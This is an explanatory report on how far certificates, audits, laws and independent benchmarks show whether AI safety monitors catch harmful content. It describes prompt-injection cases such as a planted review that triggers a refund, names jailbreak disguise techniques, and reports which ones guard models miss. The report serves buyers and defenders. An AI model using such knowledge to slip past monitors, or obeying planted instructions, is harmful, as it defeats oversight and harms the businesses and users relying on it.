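A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier makes a surveillance visit at least once a calendar year and carries out a full recertification audit in the third year. Surveillance covers internal audits, complaints, changes, and what the vendor did about earlier failings. The visits are shorter than the first audit and, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*, concentrate on the clauses about operation, evaluation and improvement, with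 only a sample of the Annex A controls. A vendor that updates its monitor every week could release about fifty versions between visits.

#### Who the auditors are

ISO/IEC bars certifiers from consulting for the companies they certify on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name. They can teach public courses if they stick to generic information, and they can point out opportunities for improvement during an audit, but they may not recommend specific solutions. These rules keep a certifier from auditing its own work. However, the vendor still chooses the certifier and normally pays it.

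Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent, at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of at least three management-system audits or ten audit days. The team leader must meet further requirements, including experience of three audits to ISO/IEC 42001. For up to two years after 2025, audits to ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, can count instead.

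Someone with this background should be able to tell whether a test plan exists, whether staff follow it and whether the results met the target. Judging how good the test's attacks were takes more specialised skill. The audit team as a whole must understand the technical area it is auditing, and it can bring in a technical expert. But the required knowledge includes machine learning, data quality, bias and risk assessment, not specifically attacks on language models.

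#### When the vendor withholds information

Before the audit, the certifier has to ask whether any relevant information is too confidential or sensitive for the auditors to see. The examples in the rules include source code, raw data, and records of how controls are designed and how well they work. A monitor vendor could have a good reason to withhold some of this, because a list of attacks that still get past its monitor would help an attacker.

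The certifier then decides whether it can audit adequately without the information. If it can't, it must tell the vendor that the audit cannot take place until they agree on access. If it can, the audit goes ahead. The rules on certificate content do not require a list of what the auditors did not see, so a buyer has to ask the vendor.

Buyers see little of the audit. The report goes to the vendor, and the certifier must keep most of what it learns confidential. On request, the certifier must confirm a certificate's status, scope and standard, and the vendor's location, although it can sometimes restrict access to this information for reasons such as security.

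### The certificate does not cover the product

Clause 8.2.2 of ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The general rules that NABCB reproduces also bar the vendor from putting the certifier's mark on a product, and they require its contract with the certifier to forbid it from implying that a product has been certified. A vendor can truthfully write that it has a certified AI management system, but if it advertises an "ISO 42001 certified monitor", the certifier should make it correct the claim. A product certifier can use the certificate as one input to a separate product assessment under ISO/IEC 17065.

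IBM's certification of Granite, its family of open language models, is a useful example because IBM also publishes the Granite Guardian guard models. Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, describe an accredited certification of "the AI Management System (AIMS) of IBM Granite" and say it "applies to IBM Granite language models". The process took less than three months. The certifier, an audit firm called Schellman, found no nonconformities, or unmet requirements.

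Other descriptions are looser. When IBM announced Granite 4.0, it correctly described an external audit of its "AI development process", but in the same sentence it called Granite the only open language model family to achieve the certification. IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* reports an audit of training, testing and data governance practices, but also calls Granite 4.0 the first certified open model family. TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* calls the models themselves "ISO 42001 certified". Someone who read only that article could easily conclude that the models had been tested against a standard.

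The certificate probably does not cover Granite Guardian, judging by IBM's public statements. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* describes the certified management system as being "for the IBM Granite language models". It presents Granite Guardian 4.1 separately, as an extra layer of safeguards, and does not say that the certificate applies to it. Gauthier and Leist make the same distinction. Some doubt remains because the Guardian models are also language models and carry the Granite name.

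The scope line on the certificate should show what it covers. IBM's web page of ISO certificates does not list ISO/IEC 42001, but a buyer could ask Schellman for the scope or search its public directory, which lists clients by company, certificate number and standard.

Even if the certificate's scope included Granite Guardian, a buyer would learn little from it about the current version. IBM already had the certificate when it announced Granite 4.0, so the first audit came before Granite Guardian 4.1. Schellman would have examined the process that later produced the model. Gauthier and Leist also say that IBM stress-tests Granite against real-world threats, which they describe as going "beyond certification requirements". That description fits the text of the standard.

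### The case for certification

A test score measures how one version of a monitor performs against the attacks the tester knew about at the time. Buyers will mostly use later versions against later attacks, so they need some reason to believe that the vendor will test each update, notice when performance drops and deal with failures. Unlike a single test, the certificate offers evidence of this.

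Suppose the online shop discovers that a planted product review got past its monitor and triggered a refund. The standard requires an organisation to correct a nonconformity, look for its cause, check for similar failures elsewhere and review whether the fix worked. A badly run vendor might instead leave the shop's complaint in a support queue, or add a rule that blocks only that review. Annex A also has controls for letting outsiders report harm and for telling users about incidents. If the vendor has adopted them, other shops are more likely to hear about the attack before it reaches them.

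The standard also requires an organisation to control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. A sensible way to do this for a monitor is to rerun the same tests before each release, to check that an update that blocks a new jailbreak does not let an old one through again. Auditors can ask for records from several releases. They have access to internal plans, complaints and test logs that few buyers would see, and they return every year. A vendor would find it harder to fabricate a year of consistent records than to write a policy it does not follow.

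An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is reasonable evidence that a vendor has processes for testing, change control and incident handling, and that it follows them repeatedly. How much this helps depends on the quality of those processes, since a vendor could satisfy its auditors by running the same easy test before every release and passing it each time. Certified vendors plausibly still make better monitors on average, if only because disorganised companies drop out of the certification process. Establishing this would require comparing monitors from certified and uncertified vendors.

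### Reading a certificate line by line

Suppose a fictional vendor, Larkfield, sells a monitor called Larkfield Screen and sends the online shop its certificate. The lines below follow the rules on what a certificate must contain. Several also appear on a real certificate that CIS (2026), an Austrian certifier, issued to Semantic Web Company and Ontotext.

| Line on the certificate | What the shop learns | What it should check |
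|---|---|---|
| The certifier's name, with an accreditation body's mark | An accreditation body has found the certifier competent and impartial | Whether the accreditation extends to ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Larkfield Ltd, Leeds | Which company and site the certificate covers | Whether this is the company that will sign the contract |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | The requirements that the auditors applied | Whether any other document on offer, such as a SOC 2 report or a claim to meet EN 18286, has been mistaken for this one |
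| Scope: the AI management system for the development and provision of Larkfield Screen, as AI producer and AI provider | The processes behind this monitor are in scope | Whether the version on sale comes from the same processes |
| Statement of applicability, version 1.2, 3 March 2026 | Which list of controls the certificate rests on | Which controls Larkfield left out, and why |
| Issued 14 September 2026, valid until 13 September 2029 | When the certificate took effect and when it runs out | When the next surveillance visit is due |
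| Certificate number AI-0001 | How to identify the certificate | Its current status in the certifier's directory |
| "This certificate does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services" | Larkfield Screen itself is not certified | Whether Larkfield's advertising implies otherwise |

The accreditation mark matters because anyone can print a certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance says one organisation claimed to be the first certified to ISO/IEC 42001 before the final draft had been published. The company name also matters because many monitor vendors have changed hands. Larkfield would have to tell its certifier promptly about a change of ownership, but an old certificate could stay on its website in the meantime.

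The shop can use the certificate number to check whether the certificate is still valid. CIS certificates carry a notice that only the CIS website documents their current validity. Schellman treats a certificate as invalid while it is suspended, but a copy the vendor saved before the suspension would look the same.

If everything checks out, the shop has good evidence on whether Larkfield is well run, at least in the part of the business that makes the monitor, but it still has no detection rate. To learn whether the monitor detects what it should, the shop would have to ask for the documents behind the verification control (the test data, target error rates and latest results), and it would still be relying on Larkfield's own measurements.

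The certificate also doesn't show whether the monitor withstands people trying to fool it. The shop could ask Larkfield whether its risk assessment covers jailbreaks and prompt injection, who carried out the attacks in its tests, and whether those people could change their approach when an attack failed. Larkfield could keep its certificate even if its answers were unsatisfactory.

The certificate does not cover whether the shop's assistant is safe with the monitor in place, because the auditors examined Larkfield and not the shop. Larkfield's certificate would still be valid if the shop's software ignored the monitor's flags and refunded every order.

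## Do other certificates, audits or laws test the monitor itself?

Other certificates, audits and laws mostly do not test the monitor itself. Larkfield, the fictional vendor, might also send the online shop an accountant's report on its security controls, an audit against the Cloud Security Alliance's AI controls, or a certificate to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Of these, only AIUC-1 routinely includes attacks on the product by an outside party, and that product is an agent, which may or may not have a monitor around it.

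Laws do not ensure independent testing of monitors either. The EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to resist attack, but that group probably includes few monitors, and most providers check their own compliance. In the United States, a regulator can act against a vendor that advertises an accuracy figure it can't support, but this usually happens after customers have relied on the figure.

### SOC 2 reports

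In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls, the rules and safeguards that protect its systems and its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria that licensed independent accountants use to assess controls over information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Every report covers security. The company decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity", which means that the system processes data completely, accurately and on time.

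In a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three months and a year, and most vendors renew the report annually.

Suppose one of Larkfield's controls is that an engineer must approve each new version of the monitor after it passes a set of tests. For a Type I report, the accountant would check that the control exists and makes sense. For a Type II report, the accountant would check a sample of releases for the approvals and test results. Neither report requires the accountant to send the monitor a jailbreak or decide whether the tests were hard enough.

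Vendors often hire a firm to carry out a penetration test, and the accountant may accept its report as evidence. The testers normally try to break into servers and accounts, not to get the monitor to classify a harmful message as safe. The two can be confused because both are attacks on the product. The buyer would need to see the test's scope to know whether anyone also tried to fool the monitor.

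An accountant could in principle examine the monitor's performance. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *A New Frontier*, auditors of AI systems may give assurance either on governance or on how the system functions, but the lack of a comprehensive framework makes it hard to decide what to measure. The vendor first has to work out which risks matter. Larkfield could then commit to a detection rate and ask an accountant to examine whether the monitor meets it, but an ordinary SOC 2 report may not cover this.

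The report is still useful for judging the risk of a data breach. The monitor reads every message that passes through the shop's assistant, including addresses, complaints and the occasional card number, and anyone who broke into Larkfield's systems could read them too. A Type II report is decent evidence about that risk, and it gives more detail than an ISO certificate because it describes the accountant's tests and any failures.

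The report lists the controls that the vendor expects its customers to operate, which might include acting on the monitor's flags. It also names the suppliers that the vendor depends on. The vendor can exclude those suppliers' controls from the examination, so if Larkfield sends every message to another company's language model, the accountant may not have examined what happens to the messages there.

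The quality of SOC work also varies. The Journal of Accountancy has reported accountants' warnings that the push for "fast and easy" SOC services may reduce quality and objectivity. The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria, and comments are due by 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). Until the revision takes effect, buyers will receive reports based on the existing criteria.

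### The Cloud Security Alliance's AI controls

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes controls for AI and instructions for auditors. Unlike the ISO standard, the instructions deal directly with attacks on language models. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) applies to companies that develop, train and distribute models, so it would suit the maker of a guard model. The controls call for independent assessments at least once a year.

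Under the control on input validation, an auditor checks that the provider has defences against manipulated prompts, including prompts that use other languages, mix text with images, or tamper with individual tokens. The auditor also checks that the provider regularly runs simulated attacks (red teaming) to find weaknesses, uses the findings to improve its defences, and measures how well those defences work. A parallel control covers outputs. Under the control on secure development, the auditor picks a sample of models and confirms that each went through adversarial testing before release.

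A monitor vendor that passed such an audit would have done more to prepare for attackers than the ISO standard requires. But under these controls the auditor verifies, reviews and confirms, and none of the steps involves attacking the model. If Larkfield's red team were two engineers with a list of well-known jailbreaks, the auditor would have to judge from the records whether that was enough, and the guidelines set no detection rate to compare the results with.

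The situation is similar for a vendor that builds its monitor by prompting another company's model. Such a vendor would probably count as an application provider. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* has auditors check contracts and testing records, and ask whether the audit's scope explicitly includes the AI functions. The scope check is useful because a company could otherwise present an audit of its billing system as an audit of its AI product.

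The Cloud Security Alliance's advice to companies goes a little further. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* recommends hiring independent assessors with AI expertise, whose methods should include adversarial testing "where applicable". Such testing is probably always applicable to a monitor. A vendor that followed this advice would have outside test results to show buyers, who should ask for them as well as the audit report.

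### When one audit rests on another

In its guidelines for model providers, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to obtain existing reports, "if available", such as SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. This is sensible up to a point, because rechecking every password rule that an accountant examined a month earlier would waste the vendor's money. The Alliance also has auditors check that the earlier audits are annual and covered the places where the provider trains and runs its models, and that the provider fixed the problems they found.

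But a buyer can end up with several documents that all depend on one measurement. Suppose Larkfield keeps a spreadsheet showing that its monitor caught 96% of the jailbreaks in an in-house test. The ISO auditors use it to check whether Larkfield met its own target. The accountant uses it to confirm that Larkfield ran its tests before a sample of releases. An auditor following the alliance's guidelines reads both reports and the same spreadsheet. The shop's own auditor then sees the three resulting documents and records that the shop has vetted its supplier.

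Four sets of auditors have now been involved, but only Larkfield has run a prompt through the monitor. If the jailbreaks Larkfield used were two years old, the 96% could be accurate but almost useless. The auditor following the alliance's guidelines is the most likely to notice, because one step is to ensure that security testing "regularly evolves to cover newly emerging threats". The other auditors could do their jobs properly without checking how old the jailbreaks were.

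The shop can find out whether this has happened by tracing each document back to its evidence. For any claim about detection, it should ask who chose the attacks, who ran them, and on which version of the monitor. If every claim traces back to the same Larkfield spreadsheet, the additional certificates may be good evidence about Larkfield's organisation but add very little about its monitor.

### AIUC-1 and its attacks on agents

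The AIUC-1 standard comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also has an interest in insuring AI. The standard combines an audit of a company's policies with test attacks on a particular AI agent. Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1*, written by a member of the standard's consortium, reports that it has more than 50 safeguards in six areas, outside testing every quarter, and a certificate that lasts a year.

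The requirements explicitly mention attacks. The control list published by LatticeFlow AI includes "third-party testing of adversarial robustness", which calls for qualified outside testers. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists third-party tests, at least every three months, for harmful outputs and for outputs outside the agent's intended scope. A monitor that changed weekly would still go through about thirteen versions between rounds, but quarterly testing is far more frequent than an annual visit.

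Some requirements do not call for a test. According to CompliancePoint, a company should "implement or document" guardrails against misuse in cyber-attacks and against catastrophic misuse. A buyer who cares about these risks would need to find out whether anyone tested the guardrails or only read a description of them.

#### Who does the testing

According to Schellman, the audit firm that certified IBM's management system for Granite, AIUC first works with the client to fix gaps in its policies and technical safeguards. It then attacks the system in production, looking for problems such as prompt injection, leaked data, unsafe tool calls, harmful outputs and made-up answers. An audit firm examines the evidence and decides whether the client meets the standard. Schellman acts only as an assessor. BSI, the British standards company, also audits for the scheme and describes its part as assessing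 governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC runs the attacks and issues the certificate.

Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* criticises the scheme because one company, AIUC, writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and has an interest in the insurance. Mindgard is a security vendor with its own interests here, but the concern is reasonable. Under the rules for ISO/IEC 42001, a certifier may not advise a client on the management system it certifies, whereas AIUC helps clients fix gaps before it runs the tests. But a company that stands to lose money when an insured agent fails has a good reason to look hard for failures.

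#### What the result says about a monitor

For AIUC-1, AIUC tests the agent together with whatever protects it, so a good result could come from any part of the system. An announcement by Schellman describes this technical testing as validating "product guardrails", which a reader could mistake for a test of the monitor itself.

Suppose the shop had its refund assistant certified with Larkfield's monitor in place. AIUC plants 200 product reviews with hidden instructions, and none of them triggers a refund. The monitor might have caught all 200. The assistant's own model might have ignored them, as Anthropic's models mostly did in the tests by Trajectory Labs. Or ordinary code might have blocked any refund larger than the order. The result would be good news for the shop, but Larkfield could not use it as a detection rate. Measuring that rate would require recording the monitor's verdict on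 each review.

A vendor might be able to get an AIUC-1 certificate for the monitor alone, because an engagement begins by defining the product or agent to assess, according to the audit firm Sensiba. But the standard would fit poorly, because a monitor that only returns "safe" or "unsafe" makes no tool calls and answers no customer questions. A vendor is more likely to certify an agent it also sells, and a hurried buyer might then assume the certificate covers all the company's products.

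A certificate's scope can be as narrow as one product. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) announced that its certified platform, aIQ Capture, had gone through more than 900 technical tests, including prompt injection attacks. That is much more testing than an ISO audit requires, but readers can't tell from the number of tests how many attacks succeeded, how difficult they were, or how a different KPMG product would do.

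AIUC itself seems to accept that results don't transfer easily between deployments. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, it recommended that important or high-risk uses of AI each get a documented conclusion specific to the deployment. By the same reasoning, a certificate for another shop's assistant would be weak evidence about this shop's assistant, even if both used Larkfield's monitor.

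AIUC-1 is also being linked to older schemes. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 certification to its public registry in June. In October the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). A buyer could get both an accountant's opinion and the results of real attacks, which is better than either alone, although the attacks would still be on an agent rather than a monitor.

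### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems much as other EU laws regulate toys or lifts. When a company puts a system on the market, the system has to meet the requirements that apply to it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is about an organisation, so it can't establish that a monitor complies with the Act.

The EU AI Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 15, these must have an appropriate level of accuracy and must resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including inputs designed to make the model err. The provider must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. These requirements are closer to what a monitor's buyer needs than anything in the ISO standard. But Article 15 doesn't define "appropriate" numerically, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies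 legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

#### Is a monitor a safety component?

A monitor could be high-risk if it counts as a "safety component". Article 3 of the Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A monitor that stops an AI system from giving dangerous instructions seems to fit the first half of this definition quite well.

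Being a safety component isn't enough to make a monitor high-risk. The component must also belong to a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, such as some machinery or medical devices, or help to run critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water, gas or electricity. A monitor that blocks dangerous commands from an agent controlling a waterworks' pumps might well qualify, but the monitor around a shop's refund assistant meets neither condition.

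The vendor's stated purpose for the monitor could also matter. According to the Act's introductory text, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. If the waterworks bought a monitor that checks only for prompt injection, the vendor could argue that it is a cybersecurity product, even though a missed injection might cause the same flood as a missed command. The definition doesn't settle the question, so a vendor would need legal advice on its own product.

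A monitor can also be part of a system that is high-risk for some other reason. A system that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk, and its provider has to make the whole system robust, including any monitor it relies on. Article 25 requires a written agreement in which the supplier of such a component commits to giving the provider the information, technical access and help it needs. A provider could use this agreement to get test results, or permission to attack the monitor. But suppliers of free and open-source components are mostly exempt, and the exemption may cover developers of guard models that anyone can download.

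#### Who checks compliance

For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system. It must test the system, but no outside body has to repeat the tests before the system goes on sale. Under the conformity assessment standard, this is a first-party check, though the provider faces legal consequences if it gets the assessment wrong. If a regulated product already needs an outside assessment, the outside body also considers the AI requirements.

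The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models. If Larkfield built its monitor by prompting one of these, the model's developer would have to test the model adversarially for large-scale dangers. Those tests would not show how well the model spots a hidden instruction in a kettle review when prompted to act as a monitor. A small guard model would be far below the threshold for this requirement.

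#### EN 18286 and the dates

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and European standards bodies wrote EN 18286 to help them comply. In the draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), "quality" means compliance with all of the Act's requirements for providers. This is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001, where a vendor largely chooses its own objectives. The draft has sections on verification and validation, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. But like the ISO standard, it sets requirements for how an organisation works.

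A company that follows EN 18286 gets a "presumption of conformity" only if the EU cites the standard in the Official Journal, where it publishes its laws. Authorities then assume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers. CEN still listed the standard as "Not Harmonized" when the formal vote on it closed on 11 June 2026. A vendor that claims the presumption should be able to point to the citation. Even then, the presumption would apply mainly to the vendor's quality management under Article 17, because the monitor's resistance to attack is a separate requirement under Article 15.

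The Act originally set its high-risk requirements to apply from 2 August 2026 for most listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. SAIG's *Recertification*, a page about certificates in AI skills, dates the political agreement on the package to 7 May 2026. Vendors and deployers should take their deadlines from the current consolidated text of the Act, because guides written before the agreement may give the old ones.

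### False accuracy claims: the Workado case

The US requires no certificate or audit for a monitor, but the law limits the figures a vendor can advertise. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for telling AI-written text from human writing. The tool was not a safety monitor, but it similarly used a model to read text and return a label, and customers could do little to check whether the label was right.

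Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose content. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model behind the tool had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing accurately, while Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. Guard models can have a similar problem when their inputs differ from their training data.

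In that analysis, the FTC describes the 53% as the accuracy on non-academic text written by AI, which would make it a detection rate. A tool that caught 53% of AI-written text with very few false alarms would do much better than a coin toss. The FTC's public documents on the settlement give no false-positive rate, so they don't show whether this tool did, though 53% is far below 98% either way.

The commission approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must keep that evidence, send the FTC compliance reports, and post a description of the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The provisions that the FTC lists don't require Workado to pay anything, but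 each later violation could cost it up to $53,088. Most of the order lasts 20 years.

#### What follows for monitor vendors

The order binds only Workado, and only for products that detect AI-made content. But the FTC relied on a general ban on deceptive business practices, which also covers claims about a monitor's detection rate. If Larkfield advertised that its monitor "blocks 99% of attacks" after testing it only on plainly worded English requests, it would run a similar risk to Workado's, because its customers face disguised attacks in whatever language the attacker chooses.

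A careful vendor would therefore publish the kind of attacks it used, the version it tested and both error rates alongside any figure it advertises. An order now requires Workado to publish a description of its evidence. If monitor vendors did this voluntarily, buyers would learn more from it than from most available certificates.

The FTC acts on particular claims, often long after a product has reached customers, so the case does not mean that it checks monitors before they go on sale. Nor does the case mean that the FTC has decided how to test them. The order requires evidence that is sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness" but prescribes no method. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring notes that the standards for such evidence are still developing, and expects them to require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

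The threat of a case could even encourage vendors to make vaguer claims. "Enterprise-grade protection" is much harder to disprove than a figure of 99%. To avoid this problem, a buyer can ask for the contract to include a detection rate, a false-positive rate and a description of the test. Larkfield would then be contractually obliged to give the shop accurate figures, whether or not a regulator ever investigated.

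### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What someone examines | Does anyone attack the product? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor's management system for AI | Only if the vendor's own plans include it |
| SOC 2 Type I report | The design of the vendor's controls on one date | Not required |
| SOC 2 Type II report | The design of the controls and how they worked over a period | Not required, although the accountant may read a penetration test report |
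| Cloud Security Alliance auditing guidelines | The provider's controls and test records | The provider arranges attacks and the auditor checks the records |
| AIUC-1 certificate | A particular agent with its safeguards, and the policies around it | Yes: AIUC attacks the agent, with outside tests every quarter |
| AI Act, high-risk requirements | The AI system on the market | The system must resist attacks, but the provider usually does the testing |
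| EN 18286 | The provider's quality management system | Only through the provider's own testing |
| FTC action on false claims | What the vendor advertised and its evidence | Not required; the reported Workado test measured accuracy |

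## What have independent tests of guard models found?

The best guard models catch more than 90% of plainly worded harmful requests and flag very few clearly harmless ones. They miss far more when an attacker disguises the request or gives it an innocent-sounding purpose. Some detectors built to catch disguised requests also flag many harmless messages that look similar. A monitor's results can also vary between tests. One guard model caught 89% of harmful items in one study and 25% in another.

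Unlike most auditors, the researchers in these studies sent thousands of prompts through each monitor and counted its mistakes. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, an exploratory comparison that Artificial Analysis ran with NVIDIA, notes that there is no common standard for evaluating guard models. Each team therefore chose its own prompts, definition of harm and settings, and these choices explain much of the disagreement between the results.

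### Plainly worded requests

The broadest recent test is BELLS-O, in which Waibl and colleagues compared 33 systems. It has separate tests for content moderation (spotting harmful requests and harmful answers), jailbreaks and prompt injections. Its request set has 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 in each of 11 categories such as self-harm, cyber-attacks and hate speech, and 300 harmless ones. The researchers wrote some prompts by hand, took others from published collections and generated the rest with a language model. They paraphrased the generated prompts to try to remove the model's telltale style. They left out borderline cases.

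Each guard model received the prompts in its own format, and every generalist model received the same short instruction to judge whether the text was harmful. The table shows some of the results for requests.

| System | Type | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | Guard model | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Generalist | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | Guard model | 93.1% | 0.3% |
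| Ministral 3B (Mistral) | Generalist | 92.9% | 1.7% |
| Lakera Guard, default settings | Specialised product | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Generalist | 89.5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | Generalist | 74.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Guard model | 70.4% | 2.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B (Google) | Guard model | 18.3% | 0.0% |

The leading guard models and general-purpose models caught between 94% and 96% of harmful answers. For both requests and answers, the differences between the best guard model and the best general-purpose models were small enough to be chance. A deployer could reasonably choose between them for this task based on speed. Qwen3Guard took 0.19 seconds per request, compared with 0.72 for gpt-oss-120b.

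The false-positive rates are less reassuring than they look because they come from only 300 prompts, which were unmistakably harmless. A monitor that flags none of the 300 could still have a true rate as high as 1.3%, or about 129 false alarms among the 9,900 harmless messages in the earlier invented example. A worried parent's question about poisoning symptoms would be a harder test.

A guard model can catch most harmful requests overall and still miss most of those in a particular category. OpenAI's free moderation service caught 74% of harmful requests overall but only 38% of those involving scams and other manipulation. Llama Guard 4 caught 42% of the hate speech. Each category has only 100 prompts, so the category figures could be off by about nine points, but the gaps between them and the overall rates are much larger.

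Accuracy also depends on the instruction. In a separate trial, a longer instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten points more accurate but GPT-5.2 less accurate, so the table understates what Claude can do. Some models also failed to give a usable verdict on some prompts. The smaller gpt-oss-20b gave one for about 1,124 of the 1,400 prompts on average, and Waibl and colleagues left the rest out of its score. In deployment, the software has to either block or allow each message, even without a usable verdict.

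### Jailbreaks and harmless messages that look like them

To test jailbreak detection, Waibl and colleagues disguised harmful requests with 13 techniques, including encoding the text, translating it into a language with little training data, framing it as role play and placing it among innocent questions. They disguised harmless requests in the same ways, so that a monitor could not score well just by recognising the disguise. They also added attacks that combine several techniques and two public collections of prompts. The full test had 19,049 prompts, of which 1,945 were harmless.

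The test covered fourteen generalist models and five dedicated detectors, which are products or small models built to spot jailbreaks or prompt injections. It did not include guard models for content, such as Qwen3Guard, so Qwen3Guard's 94.9% is not evidence of how it handles jailbreaks.

The median false-positive rate was 50.4% for the dedicated detectors and 14.2% for the generalists. Lakera Guard had both the highest false-positive rate, 81.9%, and the highest detection rate, 95.3%. The comparison is clearest on the jailbreaks the researchers made themselves, where Lakera Guard caught 85.7% of the harmful ones and flagged 53.6% of the harmless ones, while GPT-5.2 caught 84.4% and flagged 7.8%.

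This is probably because the detectors respond to what an attack looks like. One of the techniques, ASCII art, spells out words as pictures made of keyboard characters. LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit from Protect AI, flagged every request in this form, whether harmful or harmless, so it was detecting the pictures rather than the harm. Most systems instead missed harmful ASCII art prompts. Of the 19 systems, 17 caught fewer than half of them, and the median detection rate was 11.6%.

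How much these false alarms matter depends on how often honest users write messages that look like attacks. The online shop could block every coded message and turn away almost no honest users, while a service used by programmers or novelists would turn away more. The 50.4% is also based on prompts that are less varied than their number suggests, because 836 of the harmless ones are disguised versions of a single sentence.

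Newer and larger generalist models mostly raised fewer false alarms, without catching many more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 25.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its detection rate was almost the same (77.7% and 76.6%). The false-positive rate fell in five of six such pairs of models, and in three of those five, detection fell as well. Upgrading a generalist monitor will therefore probably reduce complaints from customers, but not necessarily the number of successful attacks.

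### Prompt injections

Two dedicated detectors did best at catching prompt injections. PIGuard, an open detector, caught 92.1% of them and flagged 0.3% of harmless text. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% but flagged 14.4% of harmless text. The best generalist model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 69.2%.

The generalists were at a disadvantage because they were asked about harm, and an injected command can look harmless by itself. For example, a planted product review that tells an assistant to refund an order contains no violence, hate or dangerous advice. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that asking specifically about injections might narrow the gap.

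The test used two public collections with 462 attacks in total. GPT-5.2 caught 96.0% of the attacks in one and 36.5% in the other. PIGuard was more consistent, catching 99.0% and 85.2%, but it had flagged 58.5% of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak test. The shop could probably run PIGuard on documents and tool responses without much trouble, but PIGuard might flag many harmless customer messages if those customers write in odd formats.

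### How BELLS-O revises the group's earlier result

A year earlier, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, by an overlapping team (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), compared six generalists with five products on the market: Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo, Meta's Prompt Guard and WhyLabs' LangKit. Every generalist had a higher overall score than every product across 990 undisguised prompts (harmless, borderline and harmful) and more than 5,000 disguised ones. The title refers to the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones.

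Some of the products did startlingly badly. LLM Guard caught none of the undisguised harmful prompts in nine of the eleven harm categories, and Prompt Guard caught none in six. Both did much better on some jailbreaks, since they look for the patterns of known attacks and a plain question about making a bomb has no such pattern. (The paper's main table appears to have its two detection columns swapped, as its results by category show.)

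The gap between the two groups was narrower than the conclusion suggests. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.926, but the lowest-scoring generalist, Mistral Large, scored 0.825 and the best product, NeMo, scored 0.820. The difference between those last two scores is well within the margin of error. NeMo was also itself an older generalist, GPT-3.5, running with an elaborate prompt.

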